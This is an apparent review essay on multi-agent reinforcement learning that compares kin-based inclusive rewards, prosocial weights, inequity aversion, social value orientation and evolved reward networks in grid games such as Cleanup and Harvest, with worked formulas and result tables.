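The program could calculate an agent's final reward by continuing the simulation after the agent dies. Abrantes and colleagues calculate that, in a world with room for 100 agents and γ = 0.9, getting within 0.1 of the true value would take 88 more steps. They instead estimate the reward using the surviving relatives' own predictions.

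Their method extends value decomposition, a way of training teams. Each agent uses a neural network to estimate the value of its actions from what it can see. The sum of these estimates predicts the team's future reward, and training adjusts all the networks when the prediction is wrong. Each agent can still choose its actions alone, because picking the action with its highest estimate also maximizes the sum.

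A family differs from a team in that its size changes and its members are related to different degrees. Abrantes and colleagues therefore replace the sum with an average, weighted by relatedness:

Qᵢ = Σⱼ h(gᵢ, gⱼ) Q̃ⱼ / Σⱼ h(gᵢ, gⱼ)

Here Q̃ⱼ is agent j's own estimate and Qᵢ is the value of the family from agent i's point of view. When agent i dies, its final reward is the same average taken over its surviving relatives. If it leaves an identical relative with an estimate of 40 and a half-related one with an estimate of 25, its final reward is (40 + 12.5)/1.5 = 35. If it leaves no relatives, its final reward is 0.

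The shortcut works well for families of identical agents, because a survivor with the same genes has the same relatives as the agent that died. It works less well for partial relatives. If a dead agent's only surviving relative shares half its genes, the weight of one half cancels out of the average, and the dead agent receives the survivor's full estimate, about twice what the exact formula would give.

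An error in one agent's prediction also changes its relatives' networks, so these agents aren't independent learners. Any cooperation within a family could come partly from this joint training as well as from the reward.

### Five families in one world

The first world is a grid of 50 by 50 squares whose opposite edges connect. Food grows on some squares at 0.15 units per step, up to a maximum of 3, so an empty square takes 20 steps to refill. Every agent eats one unit per step and starves if it runs out. It can move one square per step and attack an agent next to it. Two attacks kill an agent, and the killer takes half of the victim's food.

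Agents reproduce without a partner. An agent between the ages of 5 and 40 that has stored more than 20 units has a child as soon as a square beside it is free, and gives the child 10 units. No agent lives past 50. The world starts with five founders, each with a different single-gene genome, and each child is an exact copy of its parent. Relatedness is therefore always 1 within a family and 0 between families, as in a contest between five teams.

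Abrantes and colleagues trained five policies together. In each training episode, they assigned each family one of the five at random, so the same policy could control two rival families. Each agent observed the 25 squares around it, including the age, health, food and relatedness of any agent there, as well as its own position, the size of its family and the total population.

Behaviour changed in four stages:

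- Agents first learned to stay alive, and attacked everyone they met.
- They then became good enough at finding food to reproduce. As families grew, members met more often and violence within families reached its peak, which shortened the average life.
- Next they learned to spare their relatives while still attacking outsiders. Violence within families fell quickly and the average life became longer than at any other time.
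- Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce began to let younger relatives kill and eat them without fighting back. The population grew again, although lives became shorter on average.

The game's rules help explain the last stage. An agent over 40 can't have children but still eats a unit of food per step, and the game has no action for giving food away. After childbirth, an agent can pass food to a relative only by being eaten, and half the food is lost. With a gift action, agents might have learned to pass on food without being eaten.

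Abrantes and colleagues tested whether the killing helped by blocking attacks between members of one family of trained agents. They compared the family's size over 90 episodes with its size when those attacks were possible. The family did much worse when the attacks were blocked. The researchers say the same test gave the opposite result for agents from before the fourth stage, but they don't show the data. Together, the results suggest that the agents had learned when killing a relative benefits the family, and had not just gone back to attacking everyone.

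Measures of cooperation can also mislead. The fourth stage looks like a breakdown if judged by violence within families or length of life, but the agents scored higher on the measure they were maximising.

The main plot showing the four stages uses a different reward from the one above. To speed up training, Abrantes and colleagues rewarded agents for the food that they and their relatives collected at each step, again weighted by relatedness. Under this version, a family that gathers food badly loses reward immediately, while under the original it may take many steps for anyone to starve. The same four stages appeared with the original reward, but less smoothly. In one simulation, a family twice pulled ahead of the others, and the population figures became erratic when its rivals caught up. The researchers call these episodes the First and Second Family Wars.

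### Kinship as something agents can see

The program gave the agents a number indicating who their relatives were, so they did not have to work this out. When Abrantes and colleagues say that agents learned to detect kin, they mean that the agents learned to act on this number.

They tested the number's effect by setting it to zero for every agent, and families then replaced one another more slowly. When agents could see the number, members of a large family mostly met relatives who would spare them, so the family grew even larger.

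Agents may need less information about relatedness if relatives stay close together. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) studied a world in which parents evolved to feed their young without any reward function. Hiding which infants were an agent's own offspring weakened this pattern, but placing newborns at random locations weakened it much more. Children in the world of Abrantes and colleagues are also born beside a parent, so position might have partly substituted for the relatedness number.

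### The comparison with an evolutionary algorithm

Abrantes and colleagues compared their method with CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary algorithm. CMA-ES draws many sets of network weights at random from a bell-shaped distribution, scores each set by trying it out, and shifts the distribution towards the sets that scored best. Each of the five families had its own distribution. A set's score was at first the family's total membership over time, and later the family's size after 500 steps.

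Both methods used a small network of about 24,000 weights, because the computing time of CMA-ES grows with the square of the number of weights. Both ran on 20 processors. The learning agents, which used the original reward, ended up with a larger population, longer lives and more births than the CMA-ES agents.

The CMA-ES families learned to sweep the map diagonally in a line. This is efficient for a family on its own, since it reaches each square after the food has grown back, but it fails against competitors. When the researchers put the two best CMA-ES families in a world with the two best families from their own method, the CMA-ES families soon died out in test after test.

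A likely reason for the difference is that CMA-ES gets one score for a whole episode, while a reinforcement learner can use what happened at every step. But as Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge, CMA-ES was not designed for problems in which the other agents keep changing, so it's a fairly weak baseline here. The published averages also come from repeated tests of trained agents rather than repeated training runs. They show that these particular families were better, but not how often that would happen if both methods were retrained from scratch.

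### A world with partial relatives

The second world has the same food, fighting and ageing, but agents have 32 genes and need a partner to reproduce. Two fertile agents that stand next to each other have a child, which takes a random half of its genes from each parent. Each parent gives it 5 units of food. Relatedness can now take 33 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/32.

Reproduction is harder here. The founders are unrelated, so an agent that approaches a potential mate risks being attacked. If it moves away, it may not find a mate again because it can see only a short distance. With training, the founders' genes survived better. In recorded simulations, fertile agents seem to gather in one region of the map to breed, which they could do because each agent knew its position.

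This world is more relevant to the inclusive reward because its relationships don't reduce to teams, but the evidence from it is more limited. All agents shared a single policy, training used the food-based reward, and there was no comparison with CMA-ES. The published results describe survival and population, not whether an agent treats a half-sibling better than a stranger and worse than a near-copy of itself. Rosseau and colleagues object that the study doesn't yet prove that rewards of this kind lead to social structures beyond teams. This seems right, because the clearest behaviour, including the fall in violence within families during the third stage, comes from the world where agents are either fully related or unrelated, and where a reward shared by a team would have been the same.

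Neither world has mutation, so genetic variety can only decrease. If both ran for long enough, a single family would remain in the first, and all agents in the second would have the same mixture of the founders' genes. All agents in each world would then have a relatedness of 1 to each other, and conflicts between families would end.

### Three ways to reward survival

Rosseau and colleagues propose a world in which mutation keeps creating new genotypes, and three possible rewards for the agents in it. They start by defining fitness broadly, as how long a pattern of information lasts. By this definition, a diamond is fit because it is hard to destroy, and a gene is fit because it gets copied before its carrier dies.

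The longevity reward counts each distinct genotype once, however many agents carry it. If Gₜ is the set of genotypes alive at step t, the reward is:

longevity = Σ h(gᵢ, g), summed over the genotypes g in Gₜ

The combined reward counts every living agent. It is the same sum that Abrantes and colleagues use during an agent's life:

combined = Kₜ

The replication reward is the change in that sum since the previous step, so births of relatives add to it and deaths subtract from it:

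replication = Kₜ − Kₜ₋₁

An example shows how they differ. An agent has the genotype [1, 1, 1, 1] in a world that contains two agents of this type, itself included. In one possible future, the type multiplies to six copies for two steps and then falls back to two. In another, the two copies survive all three steps alongside a mutant, [1, 1, 1, 0], which shares three quarters of their genes. The undiscounted totals over the three steps are as follows.

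| | Boom and crash | Two copies and a mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Longevity | 3 | 5.25 |
| Replication | 0 | 0.75 |
| Combined | 14 | 8.25 |

The combined reward favours the boom, and the other two favour the quieter future.

The replication and combined rewards disagree because the totals stop after three steps. Over an endless future, the discounted total of the replication reward equals (1 − γ) times the discounted total of the combined reward, minus the value of K at the start. The agent can't change that starting value, so both rewards then rank every course of action the same way. One may still be easier to learn from than the other, since a birth or death affects the replication reward at a single step but makes a small, lasting change to the combined reward.

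The longevity reward can reverse the usual order of kin selection. An agent with several living copies gains nothing immediately by saving one of them, but saving the last [1, 1, 1, 0] earns it 0.75 per step. An extra copy has value only as insurance against the type dying out. Rosseau and colleagues expect agents to discover reproduction anyway, because no individual lives forever.

None of the three formulas has a final reward like the one in the earlier study. If an agent's learning stopped at death, the combined reward would strongly discourage self-sacrifice, since an agent with K = 20 would lose 20 points per step, rather than 1, by dying. Anyone implementing these formulas would have to decide how to handle an agent's death.

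### When two enemies have a relative in common

Agent A shares 60 per cent of its genes with both B and C, but B and C share only 20 per cent with each other. This case becomes more complicated when agents compete for food. Rosseau and colleagues suggest that scarcity might make cooperation worthwhile only between agents that share more than half their genes. A would then again be allied with both B and C, while B and C would be enemies of each other.

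The reward alone does not imply a threshold of one half. Suppose the world is full, and a new copy of B replaces any agent that B kills. Under the combined reward, B gains 1 − h per step from each replacement, which is 0.8 if the victim is C and 0.4 if it is A. If B's losses from fighting are equivalent to 0.5 per step, it gains 0.3 overall by attacking C and loses 0.1 by attacking A. If those losses are only 0.3, B also gains 0.1 by attacking A. A's alliances therefore depend on how dangerous combat is, and a designer who made weapons more effective could destroy them.

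The conflict between B and C also affects A's reward. With one agent of each type alive, A receives 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 per step. If B or C dies out, it receives 1.6, and if both do, it receives 1. A therefore does best when B and C are at peace, and Rosseau and colleagues imagine that it might mediate by giving gifts or limiting access to food. But if B and C are likely to destroy each other, A does better to pick one at random and help it win, even though the loser's survival would also add to A's reward.

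The way relatedness is measured limits how common such cases can be. B differs from A at a share 1 − h(A,B) of gene positions, and C differs from A at a share 1 − h(A,C). At every other position both match A, so they match each other. Therefore

h(B,C) ≥ h(A,B) + h(A,C) − 1

If A's relatedness to both B and C is 0.6, the relatedness between B and C must be at least 0.2, the value in the example. If A's relatedness to each were 0.8, B and C would have a relatedness of at least 0.6 and would be allies too. With a threshold of 0.5, A can have two allies that are enemies of each other only if its average relatedness to them is less than 0.75.

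Such triangles would have existed in Abrantes and colleagues' environment with sexual reproduction. A child of two unrelated founders shares half its genes with each parent, and the parents share none with each other. Observing how the child behaves when its parents fight would test the idea directly, without a new environment.

### The planned test in Neural MMO

For their own test, Rosseau and colleagues chose Neural MMO, a larger simulated environment in the style of an online role-playing game. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version in which 128 agents explore computer-generated maps, gather resources, trade equipment on a market, and fight with three types of combat that beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors.

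In the planned adaptation, agents lose one health point per step and recover it with food and water. They can strike at close range for heavy damage or shoot from a safer distance for less. A new action lets an agent reproduce by giving a quarter of its health and resources to its offspring. Frequent reproduction therefore leaves weaker agents. Rosseau and colleagues think the population might settle on one compromise between numbers and strength, or split into types that specialise in one or the other.

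The world would start with a single agent. Each gene of a newborn could mutate with a small probability μ, and each new combination of genes would count as a new species with its own identification number. All agents could share one large neural network that takes this number as input, so that species can learn to behave differently. As in the earlier study, the genes determine only whose survival an agent is rewarded for, and agents learn their behaviour.

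Rosseau and colleagues hypothesise that mutation, scarcity and relatedness will together produce an autocurriculum. They predict increasingly complex strategies but no particular ones, and they give no measure of complexity, so a negative result would be hard to recognise. Their prediction that cooperation should narrow as the population approaches the limit of its food supply is more testable. Agents that helped anyone with a shared gene while food was plentiful should begin to favour close relatives over distant ones.

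They described this experiment as future work in 2022 and still did so in October 2025. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of the three rewards in Neural MMO. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) shares some features with the proposed experiment but uses a different simulated world, where cells with inherited genomes feed, fight and reproduce. Genetic distance determines which cells can mate, and a separate measure of chemical affinity determines which can receive food. The study compares populations that evolve with populations that learn.

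## What other ways of valuing others' outcomes have been tried?

An agent's reward can depend on other agents' rewards without involving genes. A designer can choose a weight for the partner's reward, or subtract points from an agent's reward when outcomes are unequal. Such terms are called social preferences, and the choice of term affects who does the work, who gets the apples and how easily a selfish partner can take advantage of the agent.

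### A fixed weight on the partner's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, used the simplest social preference, a fixed weight s between 0 and 1:

uᵢ = (1 − s) rᵢ + s rⱼ

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward and rⱼ is its partner's. An agent with s = 0 is selfish, and one with s = 1/2 counts both rewards equally. Apart from a scale factor, this reward equals the inclusive reward when s = h/(1 + h), so a relatedness of h = 1/2 corresponds to s = 1/3. In the prisoner's dilemma with b = 3 and c = 1, an agent does better by cooperating if s is above 1/4.

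Peysakhovich and Lerer studied a different game, the stag hunt, in which the only motive for defecting is fear. Each of two agents chooses to hunt a stag or forage. If both hunt, each gets 2. A forager always gets 1, and an agent that hunts alone gets a lower payoff, g, which the researchers varied. An agent does best to hunt if the other hunts, but selfish learners often end up foraging because hunting is risky.

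When g = −2 and an agent expects its partner to hunt with probability p, hunting earns a selfish agent 4p − 2 on average and foraging earns it 1, so it hunts only if p is above 0.75. For an agent with s = 1/2, the threshold is 0.375. Hunting alone is less bad for this agent because it also counts the point its partner earns, and foraging while its partner hunts is worse because it also counts its partner's loss.

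One prosocial agent can be enough to get both agents hunting. Suppose both start with p = 0.65, and after every round each moves its estimate a small, fixed fraction of the way towards 1 if its partner hunted or 0 if it foraged. Two selfish agents both forage, so their estimates fall and they never hunt. If one agent instead has s = 1/2, it hunts from the start. Its selfish partner forages at first, but the partner's estimate rises with each round. When that estimate reaches 0.75, the prosocial agent's has fallen to about 0.46, which is still above its threshold of 0.375. The partner then begins to hunt too, and both estimates rise. With these numbers, two selfish agents need a starting estimate above 0.75 to end up hunting together, a mixed pair needs one above 0.6, and two prosocial agents need one above 0.375.

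The selfish partner has no reason to go back to foraging, since hunting now earns it 2 instead of 1. The prosocial agent's own reward also rises. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, the selfish partner's best response to a cooperator is to defect, so the prosocial agent would keep losing 1 point per round while its partner gained 3.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either agent's weight leads to joint hunting from a wider range of starting beliefs, and that a high enough weight in one agent guarantees it. With the payoffs above, the guarantee requires s = 1, at which the agent ignores its own reward. Their experiments used s = 1/2, which makes joint hunting more likely but not certain. In pairs of learners, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial.

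The effect was less reliable in groups of five. When four agents each played only with a fifth at the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted. When all five played with one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In another game, each player chose a level of effort from 0 to 5, with higher effort reducing their own reward, and everyone received a multiple of the lowest effort in the group. Coordination remained poor even when all five players were prosocial and the multiple was high. A player who raises their effort alone loses reward and benefits nobody, and the band of musicians faced the same obstacle over rehearsing.

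The effect of one prosocial agent also depended on how easily agents could find the cooperative behaviour by chance. In one grid game, an unripe plant gave 1 point to the agent that picked it and a ripe one gave 2 points to both. Agents moving at random often picked ripe plants, and one prosocial agent was enough to help the pair learn to wait. In another game, a stag chased the nearest agent, and the two agents had to step on it together. They rarely did this by accident, so one prosocial agent made little difference.

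As with the inclusive reward, counting the partner's reward also adds noise, which can slow learning.

### How much reward has to change hands?

A social preference changes only the reward signal an agent learns from. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), Willis and colleagues instead considered agents that commit to handing over part of what they earn. They calculated the smallest share that makes cooperation the better choice for every agent.

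If two players each give a share s of their reward to the other, each ends up with (1 − s)rᵢ + s rⱼ, the same formula as before. The results for the game with b = 3 and c = 1 are as follows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 4s − 1 |
| Agent defects | 3 − 4s | 0 |

Cooperating is better in both columns once s exceeds 1/4, so each player can keep up to three quarters of its reward. For other values of b and c, the minimum is c/(b + c). In the textbook prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a share of 1/5 makes cooperating with a defector worthwhile, but cooperating with a cooperator requires 2/5, so the players must exchange at least 2/5 of their rewards to remove the dilemma.

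The minimum share also measures how severe a dilemma is, because it shows how far individual interests are from the group's. Willis and colleagues extended the calculation to let each player give different shares to different players. An actual transfer requires known payoffs and a binding commitment. It makes cooperation rational but doesn't ensure that learners will learn to cooperate.

### Guilt and envy

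Many people dislike unequal outcomes even when they come out ahead. Hughes and colleagues built this into learning agents using a formula from behavioural economics:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The sums run over the other N − 1 agents. The α term lowers the agent's reward when others are ahead, and the β term lowers it when the agent is ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare these terms to envy and guilt, respectively.

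These terms change the prisoner's dilemma differently from a prosocial weight. With b = 3 and c = 1, a lone defector finishes 4 points ahead of its partner, so the rewards become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | −1 − 4α |
| Agent defects | 3 − 4β | 0 |

If the guilt weight β is above 1/4, an agent does better by cooperating with a cooperator than by exploiting it. Defecting is always the better response to a defector, and envy increases its advantage. Guilt therefore removes greed (the incentive to exploit a cooperator) but not fear (the incentive to defect in case the other agent does). The game becomes a stag hunt, in which agents may still fail to coordinate.

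In a grid game, agents seldom eat apples on the same step, so comparing rewards step by step would be meaningless. Hughes and colleagues instead compared running totals in which old rewards gradually fade:

eᵢ(t) = γλ eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

where γ is the discount factor and λ sets the rate of fading. Every agent could see everyone's running total. Because a gap persists, the agent pays for it repeatedly. If γλ were 0.95 and β were 0.05, being one apple ahead of everyone else would cost 0.05 on the first step, slightly less on the next and so on, adding up to 1 point before discounting. That would cancel out the apple. The best results came with β = 0.05 and α = 5.

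Guilt worked best in Cleanup. In groups of five agents with the guilt term, two agents regularly cleaned the river and the group earned a large total reward. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning, since this produces apples for others to eat, and it soon learns this by trial and error. Envy didn't help, because punishing a free-rider doesn't make cleaning any more attractive.

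In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, while envy helped a lot even when just one of the five agents had it. The envious agent fined those who took too many apples. With α = 5, being 10 points behind one rival lowers the envious agent's reward by 12.5 points per step. Fining that rival 50 points eliminates the gap and directly deducts only 1 point from the envious agent. The harvest became sustainable, although the fines took away much of the reward.

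Guilt and envy may both work partly by giving agents earlier feedback. The damage from overharvesting appears long after an agent collects the apple, but an inequality penalty comes almost at once. Hughes and colleagues tested this by delaying the penalty. Guilt then stopped helping in Cleanup, and envy stopped producing effective policing in Harvest.

Envy can also motivate behaviour that benefits nobody. In a small two-player game, one agent started with twice as many apples as the other, and the agent with fewer could press a button to remove all of its rival's remaining apples. Agents with the envy term pressed it, although they gained no apples. Selfish agents could exploit those with the guilt term, and guilt produced cooperation only when nearly all the agents had it. A designer therefore needs to know what kind of dilemma the agents will face and what other agents will be present.

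### Uniform and mixed populations

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed it as an angle. If r̄ is the average reward of the other agents, then

θ = arctan(r̄ / rᵢ)

An agent that gets everything has an angle of 0°, one that gets the same as the others has 45°, and one that gets nothing while others do well has 90°. Each agent has a target angle θ*, and loses reward when the actual angle differs from it:

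uᵢ = rᵢ − w |θ* − θ|

where w is the strength of the preference. An agent that earns 3 while the others average 1 has an angle of about 18°, so it would lose reward if its target were 45°. The angle depends only on how the rewards are divided. A group earning 1 point each satisfies a 45° target as well as a group earning 10 each, and only the rᵢ term gives agents a reason to prefer the second.

McKee and colleagues wanted to know whether agents cooperate better when their preferences differ. They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches that die once someone eats their last apple. In uniform populations, every agent had the same target. In mixed populations, targets varied around an average, with a standard deviation of 6° to 11°. The collective returns at the end of training were:

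| Average target | HarvestPatch, uniform | HarvestPatch, mixed | Cleanup, uniform | Cleanup, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 588 | – | −10 | – |
| 15° | – | 553 | – | 0 |
| 30° | – | 659 | – | 2 |
| 45° | 666 | 764 | 1 | 6 |
| 60° | – | 861 | – | 319 |
| 75° | – | 1,168 | – | 1,939 |
| 90° | 1,553 | – | 564 | – |

Uniform altruists did best in HarvestPatch, and mixed populations averaging 75° did best in Cleanup. The table has no uniform population at 75°, so the Cleanup result doesn't show that diversity helped. The mixed agents may have done better simply because they were slightly less altruistic. The only direct comparison is at 45°, where both kinds of population earned almost nothing in Cleanup, and the difference in HarvestPatch was small compared with the variation between populations.

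Rewards were also unusually unequal among the uniform altruists, with a small part of the population getting most of the apples. This surprised the researchers, but it fits the formula. An agent with a target of 90° is penalized less when it earns little and others earn a lot, so if most agents hold back, the few that eat get nearly everything.

McKee and colleagues also argue that uniform populations produce specialists, which do the same job whatever group they join. Mixed populations expose each agent to more varied partners, which matters most when agents have to play with unfamiliar agents. A follow-up, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), examines how differences in preferences lead to differences in behaviour.

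### Random shares that agents can't fully see

All these agents keep the same preferences throughout training. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) instead gave agents new preferences in every episode and partly hid them.

At the start of an episode, the program divides the agents into random groups, some of which may contain only one agent. Within a group, each agent draws a random weight for its own reward and for every other member's, and the program scales each agent's weights to add up to 1. An agent that draws 0.6 for itself and 0.9 for its only teammate counts its own reward at 40 per cent and the teammate's at 60. Agents see these shares with random noise added. The amount of noise differs for each agent and each relationship, and agents know how noisy each reading is.

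The noise gives agents a reason to watch one another. Suppose agent A knows that it shares rewards with B, but B's reading of whether they share rewards is too noisy to be useful. If A cooperates, the two probably belong to the same group, so B does well to cooperate in return, whereas defection suggests that they don't. Baker expected agents to learn to respond to their partners' behaviour for this reason, and to keep doing so even when nobody shared any reward.

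Baker tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with b = 4, c = 2 and a 90 per cent chance of another round after each one. Agents were told, without noise, that they shared no rewards with anyone. Those trained selfishly always defected. Those trained with random reward shares cooperated with copies of themselves, but defected more against an opponent that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

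Even a selfish player can gain by reciprocating in this game. Mutual cooperation earns 2 points per round, or 20 over the average length of 10 rounds, while exploiting a partner that defects from then on earns only 4. Selfish learners don't discover this, but the random shares vary partners' behaviour enough for agents to learn when cooperation benefits them.

Further experiments supported this explanation. When both agents received identical noisy readings, they ended up always defecting. When their noise differed but was equally strong, they learned to cooperate, though they often kept cooperating with an agent that always defected. Reciprocity also never appeared when teammates shared rewards almost equally and without noise. Reciprocity was much more stable when agents sometimes played against older versions of one another.

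Three agents took turns playing in pairs while the third watched, and some learned from games they weren't in. In one test, a trained agent sat out until the final round, when it played an opponent for the first time. It defected more often if it had seen that opponent always defect. In a harder test, an agent had to remember that a partner was cooperative while that partner defended itself against a defector. Agents from some training runs managed this, but far from perfectly.

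Baker also studied whether agents could form teams. In Prisoner's Buddy, five agents each choose a partner or sit out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. An agent whose choice isn't returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gains 1. Selfish learners formed no teams and earned nothing, while agents trained with random shares formed pairs that often lasted nearly the whole episode.

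In Oasis, a simulated physical world, three agents need food to survive, but there is only enough for two. An agent gains 1 point for each step it stays alive and loses 100 each time it dies. Among selfish agents, deaths were spread fairly evenly. After training with random shares and high uncertainty, up to 90 per cent of deaths fell on a single agent, because the other two had learned to keep it away from the food. Average reward rose and total deaths fell, but the excluded agent did very badly.

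The method needs a lot of training. A thousand iterations in Oasis took about 3.8 million episodes, and agents with fixed teams still did better. In Cleanup and Harvest, random sharing raised collective reward, but hiding the shares made no difference. The agents in Baker's tests with selfish rewards had already learned under shared rewards, so the tests don't show whether cooperation would last if the agents kept learning from their own rewards alone.

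### Combining altruism and fairness

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) combines concern for a partner's reward with concern for equality. An agent rewarded only for its partner's reward may accept a very unequal division of work, while rewarding only equality may lead to outcomes where everyone does equally badly. The paper went online in July 2026, but it has the format of a 2022 conference submission, so the experiments are probably older than the online date suggests.

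For two agents with positive rewards, the formula is

u = [a rᵢ^ρ + (1 − a) rⱼ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where a is the weight on the agent's own reward and ρ controls fairness. With ρ = 1, this is the fixed prosocial weight again, and lower values favour equal rewards. Take an agent with a = 0.3. If both agents get 5 points, it values the outcome at 5, whatever ρ is. If it gets 1 and its partner gets 9, it values the outcome at 6.6 with ρ = 1 but only 5.1 with ρ = 0.2. The fairness setting nearly removes its reason to sacrifice itself. Wei and colleagues applied the formula to the rewards that agents went on to receive in the rest of the episode, instead of to past rewards as in the inequity-aversion method.

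Each method was trained ten times in a two-agent version of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. An agent counted as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode.

| Method | Runs in which both cleaned | Reward per step | Equality of rewards | Cleaning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Common reward | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
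| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Selfish | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The common reward gave the agents an incentive to maximise the group's total, and they cleaned almost as much as those with the combined preference. But one agent did all the cleaning while the other collected the apples, and together they earned 42 per cent less than the agents with the combined preference. With a working cleaning beam, both agents cleaned in six of the ten runs under the combined preference, but still in none of the runs under the common reward.

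Wei and colleagues also varied the two settings separately in Cleanup. More weight on the partner's reward increased cleaning, but too much weight made both the work and the rewards very unequal. A stronger preference for fairness left the amount of cleaning about the same but divided it more evenly.

The combined preference also earned the most in two-player Harvest, with 0.72 points per step compared with 0.58 for a common reward. That comparison is much weaker evidence, because all methods were run with only one random seed, the same for each. In a five-player version, fairness had little effect on overharvesting except at an extreme setting, probably because agents can deplete the apples while sharing them equally.

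### When agents have unequal incentives

Inequity aversion treats a gap in rewards as a sign of who is cooperating. This is reasonable when agents are interchangeable, but an agent may also fall behind because its apples are worth less. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, showed that equality-based preferences can encourage defection in such cases.

One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction and gets five extra years whatever happens. The entries below show years in prison as negative rewards, with the first-time offender's listed first.

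| | Repeat offender cooperates | Repeat offender defects |
|---|---|---|
| First-time offender cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| First-time offender defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

The repeat offender is 5 years behind if both cooperate, but only 2 years behind if it defects against a cooperator. Defecting therefore saves it one year and reduces its envy penalty by 3α. Guilt can't offset this, because the repeat offender is never ahead, even when it exploits its partner.

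Demir and colleagues' main correction is to compare each agent's running total with the lowest and highest values that agent has reached so far:

êᵢ = (eᵢ − eᵢ,min) / (eᵢ,max − eᵢ,min)

In the prison example, rescaling each prisoner's rewards in this way gives both 0.67 for mutual cooperation, so the gap disappears. The researchers also allowed a stronger social preference for agents whose actions affect others more. They let agents see only the running totals of visible neighbours, which could pass on older information about everyone else.

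They tested this in Harvest with ten agents. Five got 0.5 points per apple and five got 1.5. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents fell so far behind that they stopped moving, and the others took the remaining apples. With a social value orientation of 45°, low-reward agents seemed to target high-reward ones with a beam that removes an agent from the game for 25 steps. Both groups fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. The corrected methods eliminated this difference and led to more sustainable harvesting.

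The corrected methods also learned faster in Coins, a two-player game in which each agent has its own colour of coin and loses points when the other agent takes one. With unequal rewards, the agents learned to collect only their own colour. This is partly a matter of fairness, because it doesn't always increase the total reward. If the low-reward agent takes its own coin, the pair gains 0.5. If the high-reward agent takes that coin instead, it gains 1.5 and the other agent loses 1, so the total is the same.

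One weakness of the rescaling is that it uses an agent's past to estimate what it could earn. An agent that others have always exploited may never have had a running total above 2. It would then count as doing as well as possible at 2, even if it could reach 10 under fair treatment. The designer also has to decide by hand which agents should have stronger social preferences.

### Has the designer simply put the cooperation in?

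Cooperation is unsurprising when a designer rewards agents for helping others. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, argue that even giving agents access to one another's rewards "implicitly introduces additional cooperation into the setting". Similarly, Hughes and colleagues reject a common reward as a baseline because it assumes the concern for others that they want to explain. The objection applies at least partly to their own agents, because the designer has built in an aversion to inequality.

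The objection is largely correct for simple matrix games, where the agent only has to learn which of two actions earns more, as in Rosseau and colleagues' first experiment.

In games like Cleanup, agents also have to discover how to cooperate. A social preference makes some outcomes more rewarding than others, but it doesn't specify that someone should go to the river, how many should go or when to return. The failures show that this is difficult. The 45° populations of McKee and colleagues earned almost nothing in Cleanup, although their agents lost reward for unequal outcomes. The common-reward agents of Wei and colleagues had the strongest possible incentive to raise the group's total and still settled on a poor division of work. Agents with the combined preference did better even though their reward matched that total less closely, so a stronger incentive to maximise it can't explain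 their advantage. Their preference probably made a good arrangement easier to find.

Some of the learned behaviour also differed from what a designer would have wanted. When agents were given inequity aversion, the poorer ones stopped moving, which nobody had intended. The behaviour of Baker's agents was further removed from their designer's reward, because they reciprocated even when told that they shared no reward. But they learned to do so in training that Baker had designed to make reciprocity useful.

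Morri and colleagues try to avoid shared rewards. Their agent predicts its partner's next action, then uses its own value estimates to work out what the situation would be worth if the two swapped places. When learning to cooperate, it multiplies this value by a positive weight and adds the result to its own value. The agent doesn't need to see its partner's reward, but the designer still chooses the weight.

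## Can concern for others evolve instead of being written into the reward?

Designers chose the formula for the social preferences described so far, and usually the weights as well. Animals acquired their concern for others through natural selection, so a simulation could in principle let selection find the weights. But selection usually works against such concern. If agents meet at random and the most successful individuals leave the most copies, an agent that gives up reward for others will leave fewer copies than the agents it helps.

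Wang and colleagues tried several ways around this problem in Cleanup and Harvest, with agents that learned to play while part of their reward function evolved. Taylor-Davies and colleagues used neither rewards nor learning, and studied whether parents would evolve to feed their young.

### A reward function that can evolve

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, an agent's total reward is its reward from the game plus a social term, u. A very small neural network, the reward network, calculates this term:

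u(f) = v₁ max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

Here f is a list of five numbers, one for each player, that describe how well the players are doing. The agent's own number always comes first. To compute w₁·f, the network multiplies each number by a separate weight and adds up the results. The network has 14 adjustable values, all of which evolve.

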